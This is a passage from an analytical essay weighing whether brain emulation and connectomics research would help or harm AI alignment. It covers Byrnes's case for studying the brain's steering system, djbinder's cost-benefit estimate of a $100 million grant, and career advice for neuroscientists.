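Byrnes agrees that an organisation trying to create true human emulations would probably do net harm. He still wants much more connectomics, for reasons that have little to do with emulation.

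He divides the brain into two systems. The cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large-scale learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the steering system, mostly do other things, including producing innate drives such as hunger, fear and the wish for company. In machine-learning terms, the steering system calculates the reward that the cortex learns from.

Someone who understood the cortex but not the steering system could build a very capable AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to understand the steering system first, ideally long before the cortex. The reverse is happening now, because nearly all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning system, which includes the cortex. The cortex is also easier to understand, because it repeats a fairly uniform design.

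Connectomics could change this because it would help much more with one system than the other. A map of the cortex, like a trained network's parameters, mainly records what one animal has learned and reveals little about how the animal learned it. Researchers already have tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of it, so a bigger map would add only slightly to what they know about the cortex's algorithm.

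The steering system consists of perhaps a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function. Byrnes estimates that scientists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so characterising them all at the present rate would take centuries. A connectome would show how the groups are connected, and so which ones deserve a careful experiment, though it would not reveal which cells produce compassion. Human data would be best, because our social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

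People are unlikely to learn how human drives work unless someone deliberately studies them. Developers can build a powerful learning system without this knowledge, so they have little reason to seek it. Research on drives could therefore help with alignment without doing much to speed up AGI.

The argument is persuasive about the hypothalamus and brainstem but weaker for a map of the whole brain, which would include the cortex. The critic grants that a connectome alone would not produce an emulation, but suspects that the human cortex may differ enough from the mouse's to give AI developers new ideas. Byrnes thinks smaller studies have already found most of what a larger one would show about any patch of cortex.

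A bigger uncertainty is whether AGI will resemble a brain. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes discusses why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI. If he is right, knowing how the brain generates kindness could be close to a design for a kind machine. If AGI is instead developed from language models, which learn mostly by predicting text, it is much less clear how anyone would use a wiring diagram of human drives.

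### Delaying AGI or solving alignment

When Byrnes and the critic discussed this in 2026, Byrnes suggested that they really disagreed about strategy. The critic mainly wants to delay AGI for as long as possible, and thinks we are safer while the brain's algorithms are poorly understood, whereas Byrnes mainly wants to solve alignment before AGI arrives. Each cares about both goals, but Byrnes would accept a small risk of speeding up AGI for a good chance of learning something important about alignment.

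The critic points out that people have often justified work on more capable AI by saying that it would help with safety. The critic thinks the results have been bad and that funders could not tell the good projects from the harmful ones. Byrnes replied that this is a reason for strong suspicion, but that people still have to judge each argument on its merits, treating the harm from speeding up AGI as "high but not infinite".

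They also disagree about how much delay is possible. Byrnes thinks nobody can stop basic AI research everywhere, so someone will eventually have to solve alignment, and slow projects such as mapping a human connectome should start now. The critic agrees that nobody can delay AGI forever but thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it considerably. That would allow time to enhance human intelligence biologically, and the enhanced people might be better at solving alignment.

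A further disagreement, which may matter more, is whether research on drives would solve alignment even if it succeeded. The critic doubts it would, because the research is safe only by avoiding the core of intelligence. The critic thinks researchers must study that dangerous part to learn whether a very intelligent mind's values survive its own reflection, and they need to know this to predict what it will end up doing. Byrnes thinks this sets the bar too high, because every generation hands power to the next without being able to predict what it will do, and hopes only that its successors are decent. The critic answers that we can count on our successors having human values because they are human, and that a new kind of mind would give us no such assurance.

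I find Byrnes's argument for judging projects individually more convincing, since a rule against any work that might speed up AI would forbid nearly all published alignment research. But his case depends on AGI being brain-like, and on someone being able to turn a map of drives into a working design.

### What $100 million would buy

A writer who posts as djbinder tried to estimate both the harm and the benefit in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026). The estimated harm was that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would make AGI arrive about a day sooner.

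The estimate, from an appendix written with the help of the AI model Claude, multiplies two fractions. The first is neuroscience's share of AI progress, which djbinder puts at 3%. Neuroscience strongly influenced some early ideas, such as the neural network, but has contributed almost nothing visible in the past five years. The second is the grant's share of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience, about 7%. The product is 0.21% of a year, or 0.8 days. Less favourable assumptions give about four days.

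The second fraction is based on the assumption that a dollar spent on emulation is no more useful to AI than any other dollar spent in the relevant parts of neuroscience. But the critic's main argument is that emulation research aims directly at the mechanisms AI developers would want. If it were ten times as useful to them, the central estimate would be eight days. An average also doesn't show the possibility that matters most, a small chance of a breakthrough that brings AGI forward by years.

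On the benefit side, djbinder thinks emulations could matter only if the world agreed to a moratorium on more powerful AI after reaching AGI, since ordinary AI would otherwise outclass them. Emulation teams would then have until the moratorium collapsed to finish, so earlier funding would help only if it let them finish just before the collapse instead of just after.

Let T be the number of months the teams need, Δ the number of months that earlier funding saves, and h the chance that the moratorium collapses in any given month. The chance that it lasts T months is e^(−hT), and the chance that it then collapses within the next Δ months is about hΔ. The chance that the teams finish before the collapse only because of the funding is therefore about hΔe^(−hT). This is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). It is smaller if the moratorium is very stable, because the teams would probably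 have enough time anyway, or if it is very fragile, because it would probably collapse before they finished even with the funding.

With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, the maximum is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. Djbinder reduces this to 0.3%, since the timing is unlikely to be ideal, and then multiplies it by three more numbers.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by $100 million (Δ) | 0.3 months | A guess that all work before AGI would save one month, with the grant responsible for 30% of it |
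| Time needed after AGI (T) | 12 months | A rough estimate from the laboratory steps |
| Chance that the time saved is decisive | 0.3% | A guess, about a third of the formula's maximum |
| Chance that emulations are useful in principle | 10% | A guess |
| Chance of a moratorium, if they are useful | 10% | A guess |
| Reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time | 10 percentage points | A guess that djbinder calls generous |

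On this estimate, spending $100 million would reduce existential risk by about three in a million. Smaller grants reduce risk more per dollar, and djbinder thinks $10 million might be worth spending, while $1 billion looks like poor value. The estimate is very sensitive to the guesses behind it. Raising the two 10% chances to 30% each would make the benefit nine times larger.

Djbinder calls the one-day acceleration negligible, but the grant's estimated benefit is also tiny. Suppose an extra year of preparation before AGI would reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Losing a day would then raise the risk by about 27 in a million, nine times the grant's estimated benefit. On these figures, the funding does net harm if an extra year would reduce the risk by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Most people who fear AI enough to consider emulation would probably expect a larger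 reduction than that. The comparison depends on all of djbinder's guesses, so it cannot establish that the funding is harmful, but it does show that a one-day acceleration can't be dismissed as negligible.

### If AI keeps advancing without neuroscience

AI companies are making rapid progress with almost no help from brain research. If their current methods lead to AGI within a few years, partial emulations will arrive too late to speed it up much. Emulation research would then do almost no harm, but also almost no good, because human emulations would arrive even later.

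The worry remains serious if present AI methods stall or governments restrict them. A moratorium could limit the large computing clusters that today's AI requires, but ideas would be much harder to limit, and a learning algorithm taken from the cortex might need far less computing power. The critic therefore regards emulation research during a pause as a hidden form of AGI research. Yet djbinder thinks emulations could matter only if there is a pause. Governments that used a moratorium to build emulations would have to guard the partial results as closely as they guarded AI.

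## What could a neuroscientist contribute?

Emulation research is short of people in nearly every speciality, so most neuroscientists could do useful work in it. But very little of that work would make AI safer if AGI arrives in the next few years. A neuroscientist whose main aim is AI safety will usually do better by studying the brain's social drives or moving into alignment research. Which is better depends on their skills and how soon they expect AGI.

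### Work on emulation, by skill

Neuroscientists who prepare and image tissue could help most by making expansion microscopy cheaper and more informative. E11 Bio, a small research organisation, is trying to do both with "barcoding". Schons explains in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that E11 Bio's researchers engineer each neuron to make a random combination drawn from 20 proteins, then apply fluorescent antibodies in rounds to see which proteins each neuron contains. If each protein is either present or absent, there are about a million possible combinations, which is enough to tell most neighbouring neurons apart but not to give each of a mouse's 70 million neurons its own code. Software could then match broken fragments of a neuron by their barcode. At present people have to check the tracing, which can take 40 hours or more for one complex mouse neuron.

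Anatomists could also correct the neurons that tracing software gets wrong, so that developers can train better software on the corrections. Schons estimates that correcting a thousand difficult neurons would cost about $2.5 million. Logan Collins of Washington University is trying a riskier method that combines expansion with X-ray imaging. According to Rao, Collins thinks it could eventually image a whole human brain in about a year of continuous work, but he is starting with small tissue samples.

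If no human emulation arrives before AGI, better brain maps will still help medicine and basic neuroscience. They would help with AI safety mainly if researchers used them to study the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes expects to find the circuits behind human drives.

Physiologists could supply the evidence for structure-to-function translation by recording neurons in a living animal and then scanning the same tissue, so that software could learn to predict the activity from the structure. There is some reason to think this can work. Schons cites Holler and colleagues, who found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength.

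Schons proposes recording two one-cubic-millimetre blocks of tissue in each mouse. One block would come from a region that the team records in many mice, so that it can compare individuals. The other would come from a different region each time, to cover the rest of the brain. Ten hours of recording from each block would give 20 "cubic-millimetre-hours" per mouse. Schons guesses that a useful study needs 50 to 500 of these, or 3 to 25 mice. He hopes the cost will fall to $0.5–5 million per cubic millimetre, or $1–10 million per mouse. The first mammalian dataset of this kind covered one cubic millimetre and cost $100 million.

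The plan also calls for recording at 200 frames a second. Current methods reach that speed only in smaller volumes, and they usually record in bursts of seconds or minutes. Physiologists would have to improve these methods before they could carry out the plan.

Research on plasticity is even less developed. Schons's $100 million budget for emulating an insect includes $25 million to record 50 animals and $50 million to map their brains, but for the extra cost of including the growth and pruning of connections, he writes "no guess". A physiologist who found a good way to follow synapses over weeks would remove one of the largest unknowns in the field, and would help research on memory disorders whether or not emulation succeeds. But the work could harm AI safety by revealing the cortex's learning rules, which the critic of partial emulations most wants to keep from AI developers.

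Computational neuroscientists could build the models that translate structure into function, and the field also badly needs ways to test those models. Zanichelli and colleagues note that it has no standard criteria for judging an emulation. They want tests of how well a model predicts activity, how it behaves in a body, and how it responds when researchers disturb particular neurons.

Carboncopies' Whole Brain Emulation Challenge is one attempt to provide such tests. It builds on the ground-truth data sets that Koene argued for, and he has reduced the many possible criteria for success to eight. Carboncopies also helps run a programme on decoding memories from preserved brains. The programme gives $25,000 to each of four outstanding papers, and will give $100,000 to the first team that reads a non-trivial memory from a static scan.

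This is probably the hi-fi work with the most direct use in alignment. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI systems, also try to work out what a network does from its structure. A method that passed the tests on brain circuits might be worth trying on a language model. But it might add little, since researchers can already read every connection in a language model and don't need to infer missing ones.

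Neuroscientists who specialise in machine learning could work on lo-fi emulation. Catalin Mitelut, who has worked at New York University and the University of Basel, plans to record freely moving rodents for long periods and train models like those behind chatbots to predict the animals' behaviour and brain activity. With a Foresight grant, he is also developing a "Turing test" for cloned animals, which would measure whether an observer can distinguish the model's behaviour from the animal's. The project studies how well such models capture what an animal values, and whether adversarial inputs can make them fail.

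There may be enough data to train a large model of this kind. Mineault told the 2024 workshop that about a million hours of neural recordings would correspond to a trillion tokens, the units of text from which language models learn. A million hours is about 114 years, and a mouse lives for about two, so the model would have to combine recordings from many animals. Like Stanford's model of 100 people, it would therefore be generic at best.

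Even without a human emulation, this work could replace some animal experiments, because researchers can rerun a virtual brain and switch off parts of it. Mitelut's work on values and adversarial inputs also has some use for alignment. If a model can copy a rat's behaviour almost perfectly and still get the rat's motives wrong, we should be careful about judging any AI by its behaviour. But researchers can run similar tests on language models much faster and without using rats.

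### Other uses for the same skills

Andrew Payne, who leads E11 Bio, told the 2024 workshop that connectomics could help with AGI alignment in two ways besides emulation. It could contribute to brain–computer interfaces, which could keep people involved in exploring alignment strategies, and to brain-inspired AGI, through the study of circuits that encode social instincts and control learning. He thought results might come within a decade. The work on social instincts is close to Byrnes's programme and would suit anatomists and physiologists, because most of it involves careful experiments on small groups of cells. It may also be safer than emulation research, since it avoids the cortex's learning algorithm.

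A broader survey comes from Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which describes eight ways neuroscience might help. Several suit people already working in neighbouring fields:

- Vision researchers could build models of sensory systems, find out what makes brains hard to fool, and build the same features into AI.
- People who record human or animal brains could use the data to fine-tune AI systems, so that the systems represent the world more as people do.
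- Researchers who study motivation could try to infer the brain's reward functions, which overlaps with Byrnes's work on drives.
- People who analyse neural circuits could apply their methods to the inside of AI systems.

Two of the other routes are forms of emulation. "Embodied digital twins" are models trained on brain activity and behaviour and placed in a virtual body, which makes them close to lo-fi emulations. "Biophysically detailed models" correspond to hi-fi emulation. If either faithfully reproduced a human mind, it could make an AI more robust, better at understanding what people want and easier for people to check.

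Even so, Mineault and colleagues are wary of copying whole minds. They think a complete solution from detailed biophysical simulation is probably "many years out" and would use computers very inefficiently. They also worry that a copy would keep human flaws and that small errors could change its behavior. They would rather identify particular good properties, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate, and reproduce only those. Their caution deserves some weight because they include Payne and two people who helped write the 2025 report on emulation.

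The remaining option is to leave brains and work on AI systems directly. Interpretability is the most natural choice, and Mineault and colleagues count interpretability methods inspired by neuroscience among neuroscience's existing contributions to AI safety. Someone used to recording a few hundred neurons from a moving animal would find a language model much easier to experiment on, because they could record every unit, remove any part, and repeat the experiment exactly. The results would also apply to systems people already use, so they would be useful even if AGI came soon.

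The move is easiest for people who already program and train models. A microscopist would have to start almost from the beginning and compete with people who have years of experience in machine learning. But AI companies employ neuroscientists. Matthew Botvinick, for example, attended Foresight's 2025 workshop as a member of Anthropic. *Digital minds in 2025* mentions one route into the field, the Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research, which took applications until January 2026.

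### The field as a place to work

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 even if neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. They argue that one person joining or leaving can therefore change the field's direction. This is a good reason to join for someone who already thinks emulation is valuable, but the field may be small because its goal is too distant.

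Participants at the 2024 workshop answered a survey about what was holding emulation research back. The possible answers included a lack of funding, too little expertise in neuroscience, a lack of paradigms or start-ups to guide research, competition from other AI safety projects, and a lack of interest from the wider AI safety community. A neuroscientist who joins for safety reasons may therefore find few safety researchers to talk to.

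Many neuroscientists are also sceptical, partly because of earlier promises. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013 with about €1 billion over a decade. The projects produced useful tools and data, but several of their original goals proved harder than expected. Schons complains that most of what people find online about emulation is about projects that "failed", though he concedes that some may have promised too much. He also thinks the subject sits awkwardly between science fiction and very narrow journal articles.

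This makes it risky for a young scientist to describe a research programme as emulation. Connectomics and neural modelling are respectable specialities with their own journals and jobs, and much of the necessary work fits into them. But academic laboratories tend to specialise in one method, while emulation needs recording, scanning and modelling to fit together. Stephen Larson, a former leader of OpenWorm, said that the project depended on other scientists' data and had no influence over what they collected next. Schons therefore favours focused research organisations like E11 Bio, which typically have 10 to 30 staff and funding for about five years.

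### Employers and funders

Most of the jobs are in brain mapping and modelling, at employers such as Google Research, the Allen Institute in Seattle, E11 Bio and university laboratories. These employers mostly have scientific or medical goals. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could recreate a small animal's brain function within several years, and that human emulation might happen in our lifetime.

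Eon Systems is unusual in giving superintelligence as its main reason for existing. *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* reports that Eon has scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and is scanning about one more each month. At that rate, a whole mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 42 years, although the company expects to speed up. The dispute over its "uploaded" fly is also relevant to anyone thinking of working there.

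The largest new funding is for basic neuroscience. The Astera Institute, a research funder, plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces consciousness, cognition and intelligent behaviour, in a programme led by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao. The programme could employ many of the same people, but it is not aimed at AI safety, and a better understanding of intelligence could help AI developers too.

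Foresight Institute is the funder that most clearly connects emulation with AI safety. Its *Fund the science and technology of the future* reports AI safety grants totalling $2–5 million a year since August 2023, spread across several fields. Foresight's most recent call, described in *AI-first science*, closed on 31 October 2026 and offered grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, for work such as cheaper brain mapping, better brain preservation and lo-fi emulation. The reviewers prefer projects that use AI as their main tool, can reach concrete milestones within one to three years, and might reduce existential risk from AI before an early AGI arrives. Applicants should hear back after about three months.

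Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives priority to grant applicants who will work in person at its offices in San Francisco or Berlin, which would be difficult for a professor with a laboratory elsewhere. Grantees must also publish their code, data and results. This helps other scientists, but it also gives AI developers access, which anyone worried about partial emulations would object to.

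Foresight has also continued to hold workshops. About 60 people attended Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* in San Francisco on 11 and 12 October 2025. Ed Boyden of MIT spoke about the technological path to simulating a whole brain, Bobby Kasthuri of the University of Chicago about mapping brains on an industrial scale, and Payne about what circuit mapping could achieve in five years. Emulation had a smaller place at Foresight Institute's *AI for Frontier & Meta Science* in September 2026, where it shared one of three themes with brain–computer interfaces and other work combining AI and neuroscience. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology* describes a one-year fellowship that supports seven early-career people in the field each year.

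It is unclear whether the $1 million prize for a lo-fi mouse emulation ever opened to entrants. Foresight Institute announced it in 2024 and promised details within months. The institute's staff biography *Niamh Peren* lists it among the prizes that Peren runs, and she has given a public talk about it, but the institute's home page names only two annual prizes, for nanotechnology and computer security. The $1 million would cover a twentieth of the $20 million that participants at the 2024 workshop expected a lo-fi mouse emulation to cost.

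### A student and a professor

Suppose a second-year doctoral student who analyses neural recordings and a professor who runs an established connectomics laboratory both want to reduce the risk from AI. They could retrain as alignment researchers, which would take, say, one year for the student and two for the professor.

If AGI arrives in five years, the student's and the professor's neuroscience will probably contribute nothing to AI safety, since even a mouse connectome started today might take that long. Switching fields would give the student four years of alignment research and the professor three. If AGI arrives in 20 years, switching would give the student 19 years and the professor 18, while staying would give each of them 20 years of neuroscience.

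Let p be the chance that AGI arrives in five years, with twenty years as the only alternative. Let r be how much a year of the person's neuroscience is worth for AI safety if AGI takes twenty years, compared with a year of the same person's alignment research. Staying is then worth 20(1 − p)r. Moving is worth 4p + 19(1 − p) for the student and 3p + 18(1 − p) for the professor. Staying is better only if r is above these values:

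| Chance of AGI in five years | Student | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 80% | 1.75 | 1.50 |

These figures treat every year of alignment research as equally valuable. If AGI is five years away, each year may matter more because there are so few. Giving those years triple weight would raise the thresholds at 50% to 1.55 for the student and 1.35 for the professor.

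The thresholds are fairly similar, so the decision depends mostly on r. The student's is probably below 1. He already has the computing skills that interpretability needs, and he has no laboratory or unusual expertise to give up. If he expects AGI in five years, he should start moving now and use as much of his doctorate as he can for work on artificial networks. If he expects it in twenty, he can afford to finish the doctorate first, ideally on a project that keeps both careers open. One doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory, Jeffrey Brown II, builds AI agents that help to map the brain, according to McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

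The professor's r depends on what her laboratory maps and when she expects AGI. Few people can run a large connectomics project, whereas in alignment she would start as a beginner. If she expects AGI in twenty years and can switch her laboratory to mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem, her r could well be above 1, and she should probably stay. If she keeps mapping cortex, her r is probably much lower. If she expects AGI in five years, no new mapping project is likely to finish in time to help. She could move to alignment, or stay for science and medicine without counting her work as AI safety.

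The critic of partial emulations would go further and say that r is negative for anyone trying to build an emulation, so no forecast of AGI could justify such work on safety grounds. The critic's exception for connectomics that avoids the brain's learning algorithm might cover the professor's work on drives, but not a project to copy the cortex.

Even without that objection, a neuroscientist who works on emulation gives up the chance to do a lot of good elsewhere. djbinder estimated how much a $100 million grant would reduce existential risk. Scaled down in proportion, that estimate implies that ten years of one researcher's work at $200,000 a year would reduce the risk by about six in a hundred million. With about eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving roughly 480 lives, which is a lot for one career. But the estimate doesn't include any harm from bringing AGI forward,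 which could be larger, and an able person might do far more good with ten years of alignment research.

The student also risks less by moving into alignment. If AGI turns out to be distant, he can return to neuroscience with better computing skills. A professor who closes her laboratory loses trained staff and equipment that could take years to replace, so she has more reason to try alignment research during a sabbatical before she commits to it.
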